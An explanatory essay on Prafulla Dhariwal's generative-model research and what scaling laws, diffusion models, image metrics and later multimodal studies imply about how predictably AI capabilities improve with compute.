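# What Prafulla Dhariwal's work implies for forecasting AI progress

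## Dhariwal's work and the forecasting question it bears on

Prafulla Dhariwal is an AI researcher known for work at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Dhariwal comes from Pune in India, studied computer science at MIT and joined OpenAI as a research intern in May 2016, according to Republic World's *OpenAI's GPT-4o*. Since then, Dhariwal has worked mostly on generative models, which are programs that learn from a large collection of text, images or sound and produce new examples of the same kind. Dhariwal co-wrote the papers on the language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2, and led the team behind GPT-4o, a 2024 model that handles text, speech and images together.

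Dhariwal's work bears on forecasting mainly through one 2020 paper, which measured how models improve when trained with more computing power and found the improvement regular enough to extrapolate, though Dhariwal is not known for making predictions. Most of his other work is on image and sound generators, which are useful in a different way because anyone can look at a picture and judge whether a better score came with a better picture.

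### How generative models learn, and how researchers score them

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Training sets these parameters. A program gives the model a piece of data, measures the error in its prediction, shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error, and repeats this across the whole dataset.

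The data comes as tokens, which in text are words or fragments of words. For pictures, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) used a crude scheme in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, the paper on computing power. They wrote out each picture row by row, with three tokens per pixel for its red, green and blue values, so a tiny picture of 32 by 32 pixels became 3,072 tokens.

An autoregressive model generates data one token at a time, predicting each from the tokens before it. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program picks one and adds it to the sequence. Chatbots generate text this way, but the method isn't specific to language. For OpenAI's *Image GPT*, a project whose paper Dhariwal co-wrote, researchers trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-3, on sequences of pixels. The model could then complete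 a picture much as a language model continues a sentence.

Diffusion models are instead trained on real pictures with random noise added, and they learn to estimate that noise so that they can remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps until an image is left. The whole picture sharpens together instead of being filled in pixel by pixel.

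Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of data without being trained for a particular task. Later stages make the model usable, either through further training on chosen examples or through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Dhariwal also co-wrote, with four others, the paper on proximal policy optimization, which was for years a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

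Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Henighan and colleagues estimate it as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. Researchers often measure compute in petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is the work of a machine that does 10^15 operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations, so this training run takes about 1.4 petaflop-days.

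The most important score here is the cross-entropy loss, or loss for short. It is a model's average penalty for its predictions of data it has not seen, and lower is better. The penalty on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/2, and the correct token after that a probability of 1/4. The penalties are 0.69 and 1.39, so the loss is their average, 1.04. If the model had given both tokens a probability of 1/2, the loss would have been 0.69. A loss of zero would require giving every correct token a probability of 1, which no accurate model of human writing can do, because people could often have written something else.

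Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and it expresses the same information more intuitively. The model above has a perplexity of about 2.8, so its predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 2.8 equally likely words.

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by some factor always multiplies the other by a corresponding factor. Suppose that loss falls as compute to the power of −0.05, a round number near the measured value for language models. Ten times the compute then cuts the loss by about 11%, and the next tenfold increase cuts what remains by another 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute, so progress can be very slow even when the power law is very dependable. A power law forms a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, which makes it easy to extend past the last measurement. A scaling law is a fitted formula of this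 general kind that gives the loss as a function of model size, data or compute.

### Which parts of the record are Dhariwal's

Nearly everything here is joint work, and Dhariwal's share varies a lot. Dhariwal's own publication list, which ends with work from 2023, gives the author order and marks equal contributors with asterisks. The table adds the two later products.

| Work | What it is | Dhariwal's place in it |
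|---|---|---|
| Glow (2018) | An image generator made of reversible steps, which can compute the exact probability of a picture | One of two authors, equal contribution |
| GPT-3 (2020) | A language model that picks up tasks from a few examples in its input | Sixth of 31 authors, outside the four with asterisks |
| Jukebox (2020) | A generator of music as raw audio | First of six authors, equal with two others |
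| Scaling-law paper (2020) | Measurements of loss against model size and compute | Ninth of 19 authors |
| Two diffusion papers (2021) | Improvements to diffusion models for images | One of two authors on both, equal contribution |
| DALL-E 2 (2022) | A generator of pictures from written descriptions | Second of five authors, equal with three others |
| Consistency models (2023) | Generators that cut diffusion's many steps to one or a few | Second of four authors |
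| GPT-4o (2024) | A single model for text, speech and images | Leader of the team |
| GPT Image 1.5 (2025) | An image generator and editor in ChatGPT | Multimodal Lead |

The strongest individual claim is to the diffusion work. Two people wrote each of the 2021 papers, Dhariwal and Alex Nichol, and the better known of the pair, *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, lists Dhariwal first. (GANs, or generative adversarial networks, were the leading image generators of the time.)

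Of Dhariwal's papers, the one by Henighan and colleagues matters most to forecasters, but it is also the one where Dhariwal's part is hardest to see. According to its contribution statement, Dhariwal and five others built and maintained the code for training large transformers. Dhariwal also worked with Jacob Jackson, Heewoo Jun and Alec Radford to develop the training methods and code for the VQ-VAE. This neural network compresses an image into a small grid of codes from a fixed list and can turn the codes back into an image.

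That second contribution, the compression, is a large part of why the team could study video at all. It reduces a 64 by 64 picture from 12,288 tokens, at three per pixel, to 256, and sixteen frames of video from nearly 200,000 tokens to 4,096. Some of its refinements came directly from Jukebox, which uses the same method on sound. Dhariwal helped build these tools, but the fitted laws and their interpretation came chiefly from other people. Tom Henighan ran the image and video experiments, and Jared Kaplan led the data analysis and wrote the paper.

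GPT-4o raises the opposite problem, since public credit for it went to one person. In May 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the model would not have happened without Dhariwal's "vision, talent, conviction, and determination" over a long period. Altman's next sentence, as quoted by Republic World, also credits "the work of many others", but that part got less attention. The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Prafulla Dhariwal?* introduced him as "the brain behind" the model. Dhariwal's own post that week called the launch "a huge org-wide effort", according to *Lessons from Prafulla Dhariwal*, a compilation of quotations. Leading a team is a real contribution, but we can't tell from it which technical ideas in GPT-4o were Dhariwal's.

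Dhariwal's most recent known title is Multimodal Lead, from the credits for GPT Image 1.5. OpenAI's *新しい ChatGPT Images が登場* (2025), the Japanese edition of the announcement of 16 December 2025, lists Dhariwal among six people under project leadership. OpenAI has since released more image models, with *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) in September and *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) in November. No later source turned up that confirms the title or reports a departure or a new role.

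A search found no public statements by Dhariwal on scaling forecasts or AI timelines. The closest is a line in the scaling-law paper's discussion, where Henighan and colleagues suggest that "perhaps" many capabilities lie on a spectrum, with more of them becoming available as scale increases. The line is poor evidence of what Dhariwal himself expects, because Kaplan wrote the text and the paper has 19 authors.

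### Three premises behind a forecast

Someone who wants to get from results like these to a prediction, say that AI will be able to do a certain job by a certain year, has to assume roughly the following:

1. More compute lowers loss predictably.
2. Lower loss brings better output and new abilities.
3. Compute and methods advance at a rate that people can put dates on.

Any one of these can fail while the other two hold, and evidence for one is not evidence for the rest. Readers can easily forget this because a chart of loss against compute looks much like a chart of progress against time.

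The scaling-law paper directly tests the link from compute to loss. Henighan and colleagues trained models of many sizes on several kinds of data and fitted curves to the results. They can use those curves to forecast a loss, or the model size needed to reach one. The premise would fail if the curve bent beyond the largest model anyone had measured, or if developers ran out of suitable data. A fitted curve also applies only to a particular training recipe, so someone has to fit it again if the architecture or the data changes.

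Predicting abilities from loss is harder, because the loss is an average over all the tokens a model predicts. Suppose a page of 1,000 tokens contains one sum, whose answer is a single token. If the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 1/10 to 9/10, the model goes from usually getting the sum wrong to usually getting it right. But the penalty on that token falls by only 2.2, and the average over the page by about 0.002, so a forecaster who watched only the loss would hardly notice. The loss can also fall because a model has become better at predicting punctuation or common phrases, without improving much at anything users care about. At the start of their paper, Henighan and colleagues ask how improvements in loss carry over to performance on other tasks, and they treat the question as open.

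Dhariwal's image work has evidence on both sides of this. Glow learned by maximizing the probability it gave to real pictures, which amounts to minimizing the loss. Its abstract, as quoted in *Lessons from Prafulla Dhariwal*, reports that this plain objective was enough for "realistic-looking synthesis" of large images. That supports the premise, at least in the modest sense that training on loss alone can produce good pictures. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs* complicates the premise with a technique that uses a second network, a classifier, to steer the picture during generation, making images more convincing but less varied. The steering happens after training, so it improves the pictures without changing the diffusion model's own loss, and a forecast from loss alone can miss that improvement.

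Only the third premise brings in dates, which depend on budgets, chip supply, electricity and new ideas, none of which appear in a scaling law. Danny Hernandez, a former OpenAI researcher, helped show that the compute in the largest training runs grew tenfold a year between 2012 and 2017, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. Five years at that pace multiplies compute by 100,000, which would reduce the loss to about 56% of its starting value under the illustrative power law above. If compute grew only threefold a year, the same reduction would take about ten and a half years. The scaling law would be equally accurate in either case, but a forecaster who had assumed the faster pace would be off by more than five years.

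Better methods make the date even more uncertain. Hernandez also helped measure algorithmic progress, the rate at which new techniques reduce the compute needed for a given result, and found it faster than Moore's law, the doubling of transistors per chip about every two years. Averaged over many small improvements, such a rate may be steady enough to extrapolate, but individual advances are harder to predict. A forecaster could use a curve fitted in 2020 to models that draw pictures pixel by pixel to estimate how much those models would improve with more compute, but not to predict the year in which diffusion models would overtake GANs.

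## How predictably loss falls with compute in text, images, video and mathematics

The first premise has held up well so far. A single formula fitted the loss on every kind of data that Henighan and colleagues tried, and later studies have mostly found the same shape of curve. The 2020 paper's advice on dividing compute between bigger models and more data has held up much less well.

### One formula for several kinds of data

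The network was an autoregressive transformer. The researchers changed its width, depth and learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) a little between kinds of data, and otherwise left it alone. They trained models with anywhere from about ten thousand parameters to around a billion, on:

- about 100 million images from the web, shrunk to 8, 16 or 32 pixels a side, plus compressed versions at 64 pixels
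- about 100 hours of video, in compressed clips of sixteen frames
- pairs of images and captions, where a model predicted the picture from the caption or the caption from the picture
- mathematics problems from a program that generates them, with only the answers counting toward the loss

For text they trained nothing new and used GPT-3's results.

For each kind of data, they followed the loss of every model during training and picked out the lowest loss that any model had reached at each level of compute. They then fitted this formula to those lowest points:

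L(C) = L∞ + (C₀/C)^α

C is compute in petaflop-days, and L(C) is the loss at that compute. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which the curve approaches as compute grows. The other term, (C₀/C)^α, is the reducible loss. The exponent α sets how fast it shrinks, and C₀ is the compute at which it would equal 1.

| Data | Fitted floor, L∞ | Exponent, α | Effect of ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | none | 0.048 | cuts total loss by 10% |
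| Images, 8×8 | 3.13 | 0.19 | cuts reducible loss by 35% |
| Images, 16×16 | 2.64 | 0.16 | cuts reducible loss by 31% |
| Images, 32×32 | 2.21 | 0.10 | cuts reducible loss by 21% |
| Video | 0.95 | 0.14 | cuts reducible loss by 28% |
| Mathematics, harder test | 0.14 | 0.17 | cuts reducible loss by 32% |

The table lists no floor for text because results from even the largest language models didn't allow a meaningful estimate of one. The 10% for text is therefore a reduction in the total loss, while the other percentages apply only to the part above the floor.

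For 32×32 images, the formula gives a reducible loss of about 0.143 at 1 petaflop-day and 0.114 at 10. With the floor of 2.21 added, the total loss falls from about 2.35 to 2.32, or just over 1%. A forecast of no improvement would therefore have been wrong by only about 1%. So a small percentage error is little evidence of a good loss forecast unless we know how far the loss was expected to fall.

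A 1% fall in loss per token can still be a large change, because a 32×32 picture has 3,072 tokens and the small gains add up. The tenfold increase in compute lowers the picture's total loss by about 90 nats, so the better model gives a typical real picture a probability roughly 10^39 times as high.

The smallest models did worse than the fitted trend on larger images and on video. The researchers also left two types of probability problem out of the mathematics curve, because some larger models had a higher loss on them than smaller ones, even while getting more answers right.

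The floor is also harder to interpret than the name "irreducible" suggests. Henighan and colleagues take it to be the randomness in the data, assuming that a large enough transformer could in principle learn the data perfectly. For 32×32 images, fits against compute and model size give almost the same floor, 2.21 and 2.20. For mathematics, they give 0.14 and 0.28, though the true value should be zero because each question determines its answer. The mathematics floor is therefore just a fitted parameter, and better models might well go below it.

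### What a flat curve can hide

Henighan and colleagues tested whether an image model still learns anything useful once its loss has almost stopped falling. They used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, shrunk to 32×32 pixels. They took models that had learned to generate small pictures, replaced the last layer with one that outputs a label, and trained the whole network further on the labelled photographs. For comparison, they also trained the same networks from random starting values to predict the labels.

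The earlier training helped large models a lot but made almost no difference to small ones. Classification loss and the error rate both kept falling along a power law as the models grew, even well past ten million parameters, where the loss on generating pictures was already close to its floor. The result relates classification to model size, not to compute, and covers one task with labelled examples, but it is a good reason not to treat a flattening loss curve as the end of progress.

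The mathematics results address whether larger models have an advantage that loss doesn't capture. The researchers trained models on generated problems at difficulty levels 3 to 10 and tested them on levels up to 19. Larger models did better on the harder problems, but only because they had a lower training loss. Models of different sizes with the same training loss did about equally well. A forecaster could therefore predict performance on the harder problems from training loss without knowing the model's size. The results also suggest that size by itself doesn't help models generalize beyond their training data.

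### How far the text curve extended

Henighan and colleagues fitted most of their curves to runs they had already finished. GPT-3 was a stronger test because the power law for text had been set out before the model existed, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (January 2020), by Jared Kaplan and others. For the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), researchers then trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The loss deviated only slightly from the earlier trend over another factor of 100 in compute. With an exponent of 0.048, that much extra compute should cut the loss by about 20%, which is a substantial change to predict.

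### The advice that went wrong

A fixed amount of compute can train a large model on few tokens or a smaller model on more. Henighan and colleagues found that the best model size grew as about C^0.7 on every kind of data, with fitted exponents between 0.64 and 0.75, and they called this agreement a surprise. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the number of tokens grows only as about C^0.3. With 100 times the compute, the best model is therefore about 25 times larger and is trained on only 4 times as many tokens. Henighan and colleagues concluded that as compute grows, most of the increase should go to bigger models.

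For text, the advice on how to split compute between model size and training tokens was wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 language models and estimated the best split in three ways. They found that the best model size grows as compute raised to the power of 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46, depending on the method. A developer with 100 times the compute should therefore train a model about 10 times larger on about 10 times as many tokens.

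DeepMind tested this by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute budget it had used for its 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher and GPT-3 had each trained on 300 billion. Chinchilla beat both on a wide range of tasks.

Hoffmann and colleagues trace much of the error to the learning rate, which developers usually lower gradually over a run. In the earlier text study, every model followed the same long schedule, and the researchers used losses from partway through as estimates for shorter runs. But a model stopped partway still has a high learning rate, so its loss is worse than that of a model whose schedule ends there. The earlier study also relied mostly on small models, many with fewer than 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

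Because of this mistake, the old loss curve overestimated the loss that the same compute could achieve, though it still described models trained in the old way reasonably well. Developers also don't always aim for the lowest loss per unit of training compute. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, some deliberately train small models on far more than Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheap to run. A forecaster therefore needs to know what a developer is optimizing for as well as the budget.

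### Two trends that had to cross

Henighan and colleagues had themselves noticed that their trends could not all continue. Besides L(C), they measured L(D), the lowest loss a model can reach by learning from D tokens, regardless of its size or how many times training repeats the data. They advised increasing data so slowly that, for 16×16 images, the number of tokens would only double when compute grew about fifteenfold. If both trends continued far enough, L(C) would fall below L(D), meaning that a model would reach a lower loss than its training data allows.

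So at least one of L(C), L(D) and the trend for the best model size had to break by the crossing point. The researchers couldn't reliably estimate when or at what budget this would happen, because changing the exponent for model size by just 5% moved the crossing point a long way. They suggested that larger models learn more from each pass over the data, until a single pass extracts nearly everything. L(C) would then bend to follow L(D), and developers would need to put more of their budget into data.

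One commentator soon used this to forecast progress in text models. GPT-3 already seemed close to the limit its data allowed, so further progress would depend on finding more text, and there didn't seem to be much more. GPT-3's training data included 410 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the commentator assumed this was the whole archive. On this reasoning, training on text alone would stop producing gains not far beyond GPT-3, and its successor would have to improve by training on images and other data. The commentator said the underlying argument might be wrong.

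Data came to matter more, as forecast, but the forecast that text would soon run short was wrong. The 410 billion tokens were only what remained after OpenAI filtered 41 monthly snapshots for quality and removed duplicates. Chinchilla, trained on more than four times as much text as GPT-3 and no images, soon beat it. By 2026, *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) could assume 15 trillion different tokens of text in a worked example.

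The part of the commentator's prediction that came true did so for a partly different reason. The commentator expected the old advice to work until about GPT-3 and then stop, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that it had been wrong at smaller budgets too. Their own formula, which avoids the crossing, gives the loss as E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens and the other letters are fitted constants. Even an infinitely large model would have a loss of E + B/D^β, and any real model has a higher one, so the formula can't predict that a model will learn more than its data allows.

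### What later multimodal studies found

Hoffmann and colleagues studied only text, which left open whether C^0.7 was right for images. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models from scratch on mixtures of text and images. Averaged over their test data, loss fell as compute to the power of −0.049, almost exactly GPT-3's rate. Their models took images as input but produced only text, so this is a limited test of image generation.

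Four studies from 2026 also estimated the best split of compute between model size and data: *Beyond Language Modeling*; *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues); *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues); and a study by Khandelwal and colleagues. The table gives the exponent for how the best model size grows with compute, so 0.5 means that model size and data should grow equally fast.

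| Study | Text | Images, or images with text |
|---|---|---|
| Henighan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.64 to 0.75 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.46 to 0.50 | not studied |
| Shukor and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.52 to 0.53 |
| *Beyond Language Modeling* | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Wu and colleagues | 0.65 | 0.62 to 0.69 |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.42 to 0.43 | 0.46 to 0.57 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.50 |

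Some of this spread comes from different ways of measuring model size, but design choices clearly matter too. Chen and colleagues got an exponent of 0.46 for image-text data when they gave the model a ready-made network for processing images, and 0.57 when it had to learn this from raw pixels. Shukor and colleagues got 0.36 when they switched to a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. I think the table is strong evidence against one exponent holding everywhere, even though the loss keeps following the same general formula.

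How much new data a developer needs also depends on the type of model. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that for their autoregressive models, a second pass over the same images is worth 63% of a pass over new ones, and a third pass only 23%. Diffusion models seem to tolerate far more repetition. Besnier, Cao and colleagues trained such models on driving video in *How Far Can 5.500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026). When they cut the footage from 5,500 hours to 55 and repeated it to keep the amount of training the same, the loss of a mid-sized model rose only from 0.0939 to 0.0980. They suspect this is because each pass adds new random noise to the clips.

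### Predictions checked against new runs

The driving study also made a forecast before a large run and then published the result. Besnier and colleagues fitted the usual curve to more than 200 runs, with models of up to 1.1 billion parameters, and used it to plan a model with 9 billion. (Their loss is the average squared error in a denoising estimate, not cross-entropy, but the formula has the same form.)

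The curve predicted a loss of 0.0753, and the model reached 0.0781. The error was 3.6%, even though the model trained on 20% more samples than the prediction assumed. The 1.1-billion-parameter model had already reached 0.0828, so the predicted improvement was 0.0075 and the actual improvement was 0.0047, more than a third smaller. The forecast still beat an assumption of no change, which would have been off by 6%. Besnier and colleagues think the shortfall probably arose because they had to lower the learning rate during the large run to keep it stable. If so, this is awkward for forecasters, because very large runs are the most likely to require changes to the training method.

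Khandelwal and colleagues checked their formula on three new runs, predicting the loss for text, images and audio separately in each. Eight of the nine predictions were within 2.6% of the measured loss. The exception was the text loss in a run that took a model trained only on text and continued its training on data that was only one-fifth text. That loss jumped and did not settle.

In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) predicted losses well when adding images to text training, including for a 3.5-billion-parameter model left out of the fit. Their formula needed extra terms for the mix of data and for when the images were introduced, and it still failed to predict text loss if they stopped training on text entirely.

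*Pixel is All You Need* (2026) studied models that work directly on pixels and predicted the error rate of a model about 3.5 times larger than any in the fit. The measured error was 2% below the prediction on text tasks and 8% above it on a curve-tracing task. Chen and colleagues found that when their models learned from raw pixels, the image-text loss fell slowly at first and then dropped sharply partway through training. Their final curve is smooth because the best models at every budget had already passed the drop. Anyone extrapolating from the early part of a single run would have missed the drop.

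A small error in the exponent also matters more the further a forecast extends beyond the test runs, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes. The effect is fairly mild for text. If the true exponent were 0.050 instead of 0.048, the predicted loss would be off by about 0.5% after a tenfold increase in compute and 1.8% after a 10,000-fold increase.

The floor is a bigger problem, because curves with and without one can look almost the same over the range anyone has measured, but the curve without one will eventually predict losses below the other's floor. Henighan and colleagues fitted no floor for text, while Hoffmann and colleagues estimated one of about 1.69 on their own data.

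## How generated images, music and speech improved, and what people had predicted

Loss trends were a poor guide to when generated pictures would start to look real. The 2020 loss curves implied that a near-perfect model of even tiny pictures was far out of reach. Yet less than a year later, Dhariwal and Alex Nichol built a model that made convincing pictures with 256 times as many pixels, largely by changing the method.

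### The compute needed for a perfect picture

Henighan and colleagues used their fitted curves to estimate the compute needed to model small pictures almost perfectly. The estimates below are for a reducible loss of 1 nat per image (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). At that loss, the probability the model assigns to a typical real picture would be within a factor of about 2.7 of the true probability.

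| Picture size | Estimated compute for 1 nat per image |
|---|---|
| 8×8 pixels | 1.9 × 10^3 petaflop-days |
| 16×16 pixels | 1.7 × 10^10 petaflop-days |
| 32×32 pixels | 2.7 × 10^26 petaflop-days |

GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop-days to train, so the 8×8 target was feasible, and models with a billion parameters came close to it. The 32×32 target would take 7 × 10^22 times as much compute as training GPT-3.

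That last number is very uncertain, partly because it depends on an exponent that was rounded to 0.10. True values between 0.095 and 0.105 would give estimates from 1.5 × 10^25 to 6.6 × 10^27, if the loss at 1 petaflop-day stayed the same. The floor is also uncertain. Its two fitted values differ by only 0.01 nats per token, but that adds up to about 31 nats over a whole picture, far more than the 1 nat the estimate concerns.

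The estimate is also a poor guide to usefulness. Henighan and colleagues don't expect practical tasks to need a perfect model of real-world images, and their own 8×8 models were nearly perfect at modeling pictures too small to be much use. The loss measures how far a model is from perfection, but a forecaster can't tell from the curve how close it has to get before people find the pictures convincing.

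### Music in 2020

Music generation was further behind. *Jukebox* (Dhariwal, Jun and colleagues, 2020) trained an autoregressive model on 1.2 million songs. Four minutes of CD-quality sound contain about 10 million values, so it first compressed the audio into codes at three levels of detail. A transformer with 5 billion parameters generated the coarsest codes, and two smaller transformers generated the finer ones.

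Jukebox took about an hour to generate the coarse codes for one minute of music and another 8 hours to add the detail, so a three-minute song took more than a day. The results often sounded good over short stretches, but the main model could only take in about 24 seconds at a time, and its songs had no repeating choruses. The audio was sometimes scratchy, and the training songs were mainly in English.

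Making the main model larger helped up to a point. With 1 billion parameters, it was too small to sing. With 5 billion, it was more musical, stayed coherent for longer and began to sing, but mostly in babble. The words became intelligible only after the researchers gave the model lyrics and restricted the training data mainly to English songs. They judged these results by ear because they thought averaged listener ratings and automatic scores weren't very meaningful for music, so there was no curve of musical quality to extrapolate.

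### How a diffusion model makes a picture

For images, the big change of method was diffusion. Training starts with a real picture, x₀. A program picks a random step t, draws some random noise ε and mixes the two:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, so later steps contain less picture and more noise. When ᾱ_t is 0.25, for example, the program multiplies the picture by 0.5 and the noise by about 0.87. The network receives the mixture and the step number and estimates the noise. Its loss is the squared difference between that estimate and the noise that was added.

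The program generates a picture by starting with pure noise and removing the noise in steps. At each step, it uses the network's estimate to work out what a slightly cleaner picture would look like on average, then picks one at random from a narrow bell curve around that average.

Generating pictures this way was slow at first. In *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Nichol and Dhariwal (2021) trained models with 4,000 steps, and each picture took several minutes on a modern graphics chip. But when the network also learned how wide the bell curve should be, they could skip all but 100 steps and still get nearly the best quality.

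### What FID measures

Researchers needed a way to compare these pictures with those from GANs, which don't assign probabilities to images and so have no comparable loss. The usual choice was FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance. A program passes a large set of real pictures and a large set of generated ones through Inception-V3, a network trained to classify photographs, and records the network's internal features for each picture. It then compares the average features of the two sets (μ) and how the features vary together (Σ):

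FID = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Identical statistics give a score of zero. A model can score badly because its pictures look wrong or because they are too alike.

FID has several weaknesses. It scores a whole set of pictures, so it can't be used to judge any single one. It also depends on details of the test. Nichol and Dhariwal found that using 50,000 generated pictures instead of 10,000 lowered the same model's score by roughly 2 points. And the features come from a classifier, so they reflect what that classifier learned to detect.

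### Better likelihood, worse pictures

Nichol and Dhariwal also tested how well diffusion models scale by training four sizes of model on 64×64 ImageNet pictures and tracking FID and the loss on held-out images. As compute grew, FID fell roughly along a power law, while the loss fit a power law less closely. They called the results preliminary, and both trend lines depended on an assumed lower limit. Still, image quality, as measured by FID, seems to have been at least as predictable as loss, provided the method stayed the same.

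The same paper shows that a model can score better on likelihood, the probability it gives to real pictures, and still have a much worse FID. The researchers trained one model mainly on the simple noise-estimation loss and another directly on a bound on the likelihood. After 1.5 million training steps, the second had the better likelihood score, 3.53 bits per color value against 3.57, but a worse FID, 40.1 against 19.2.

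A likely reason is that the steps with the least noise contribute most to the likelihood, and those steps deal with details too fine for people to see. A forecaster who ranked the two models by likelihood would have picked the one that made worse pictures.

### Guidance, or trading variety for realism

A few months later, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, set out to close the remaining gap with GANs. They suspected that GANs had two advantages, a more refined network design and the ability to trade variety for realism. Changes to the diffusion model's network design cut FID by about 3 points at the same number of training steps. To let diffusion models trade variety for realism too, they used classifier guidance.

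They trained a classifier to recognize what a picture shows even when it is noisy. At each step of generation, the program asks which small change to the picture would make the classifier more confident in the desired label, y, and shifts the next picture that way:

x_{t−1} ~ N(μ + s Σ ∇ log p(y | x_t), Σ)

Here μ and Σ are the center and spread of the bell curve from the ordinary method. The term ∇ log p(y | x_t) is the direction that most increases the classifier's confidence, and s sets how strongly the method pushes in that direction.

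For 256×256 pictures, Dhariwal and Nichol measured realism as the share of generated pictures that fall within the range of real ones, and variety as the share of real pictures that fall within the range of generated ones. Without guidance, realism was 0.69 and variety was 0.63. Realism rose to 0.82 at s = 1 and 0.88 at s = 10, while variety fell to 0.52 and then 0.32. FID improves with both qualities, so it was best at the middle setting, s = 1, where it was 4.59, compared with 10.94 without guidance and 9.11 at s = 10.

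The table compares the diffusion models' FID with the best GAN FID in the paper at each image size. The last column shows the FID when a second diffusion model enlarges a smaller image.

| Picture size | Best GAN | Diffusion, no guidance | With guidance | With guidance and enlarging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128×128 | 3.36 | 5.91 | 2.97 | not reported |
| 256×256 | 6.95 | 10.94 | 4.59 | 3.94 |
| 512×512 | 8.43 | 23.24 | 7.72 | 3.85 |

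Adding guidance took the diffusion models from worse than the best GAN to better at all three image sizes, though only slightly better at 128×128.

One reasonable objection is that guidance could improve these scores without making the pictures better, because it pushes pictures toward what a classifier scores highly, and FID relies on a classifier's features. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) compares the technique to an adversarial attack, in which someone alters a picture to fool a classifier, and asks whether this partly explains the good results. Dhariwal and Nichol report that they could strengthen the guidance tenfold without producing adversarial pictures, but people's judgments of the pictures answer the objection better.

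### What people preferred

*GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) applied guidance to generating images from captions, mostly using a version without a separate classifier. In this version, the network estimates the noise twice, once with the caption and once without, and the program exaggerates the difference between the two estimates.

The researchers compared GLIDE with DALL-E, OpenAI's earlier autoregressive image generator. GLIDE had 3.5 billion parameters to DALL-E's 12 billion, but was trained on the same data with roughly the same compute. People preferred GLIDE's pictures for realism 87% of the time and for matching the caption 69% of the time, even though a separate model had selected DALL-E's best attempts. Some of GLIDE's advantage came from DALL-E's image compression, which blurred its pictures. When the researchers put GLIDE's pictures through the same compression,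 its win rates fell to 66% for realism and 61% for matching the caption.

Automatic scores didn't always match people's preferences. Guiding image generation with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a caption, greatly improved the CLIP score, but people preferred the images made without it, both for realism and for how well they fit the caption. FID, another automatic score, was best when guidance was weaker than people preferred.

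The most useful test for forecasters compared the effects of guidance and model size. Nichol and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter version of GLIDE and had people compare its images with those from the full-size model, with and without guidance. They converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

| Model | Realism, no guidance | Realism, guided | Caption match, no guidance | Caption match, guided |
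|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million parameters | −132 | 28 | −136 | 71 |
| 3.5 billion parameters | −24 | 133 | −27 | 141 |

Guidance added 160 points to the small model's realism rating, while making the model almost 12 times larger added 108. The ratings imply that people would prefer the small guided model to the large unguided one about 57% of the time for realism and 64% for matching the caption.

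With guidance, the larger model still scored 105 points higher on realism than the smaller one, almost the same gap as without guidance. Two model sizes are weak evidence, but the result suggests that a forecaster who fitted a curve to unguided models could have predicted the benefit of scale correctly and still badly underestimated the quality of the next system.

### GPT-4o's speech and pictures

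Speech also improved through a change of design. ChatGPT's earlier voice mode used three models in sequence. The first turned speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and the third read it aloud. According to OpenAI's launch post, *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), this took 2.8 seconds on average with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. GPT-4o handled the audio directly and replied in 0.32 seconds on average and 0.23 at its fastest, about as quickly as people answer each other. Nobody could have predicted this speedup from the loss curve of any of the three older models.

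OpenAI was too optimistic about the release date, though. It had planned to give the new voice mode to a small group of subscribers in late June 2024, then said it needed another month.

OpenAI took longer to release image generation. *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of 25 March 2025, presented the feature as part of the language model itself. In a post with the same title, the software developer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI had shown the feature in May 2024 but took more than ten months to release it, and that Google's Gemini had released its own version first.

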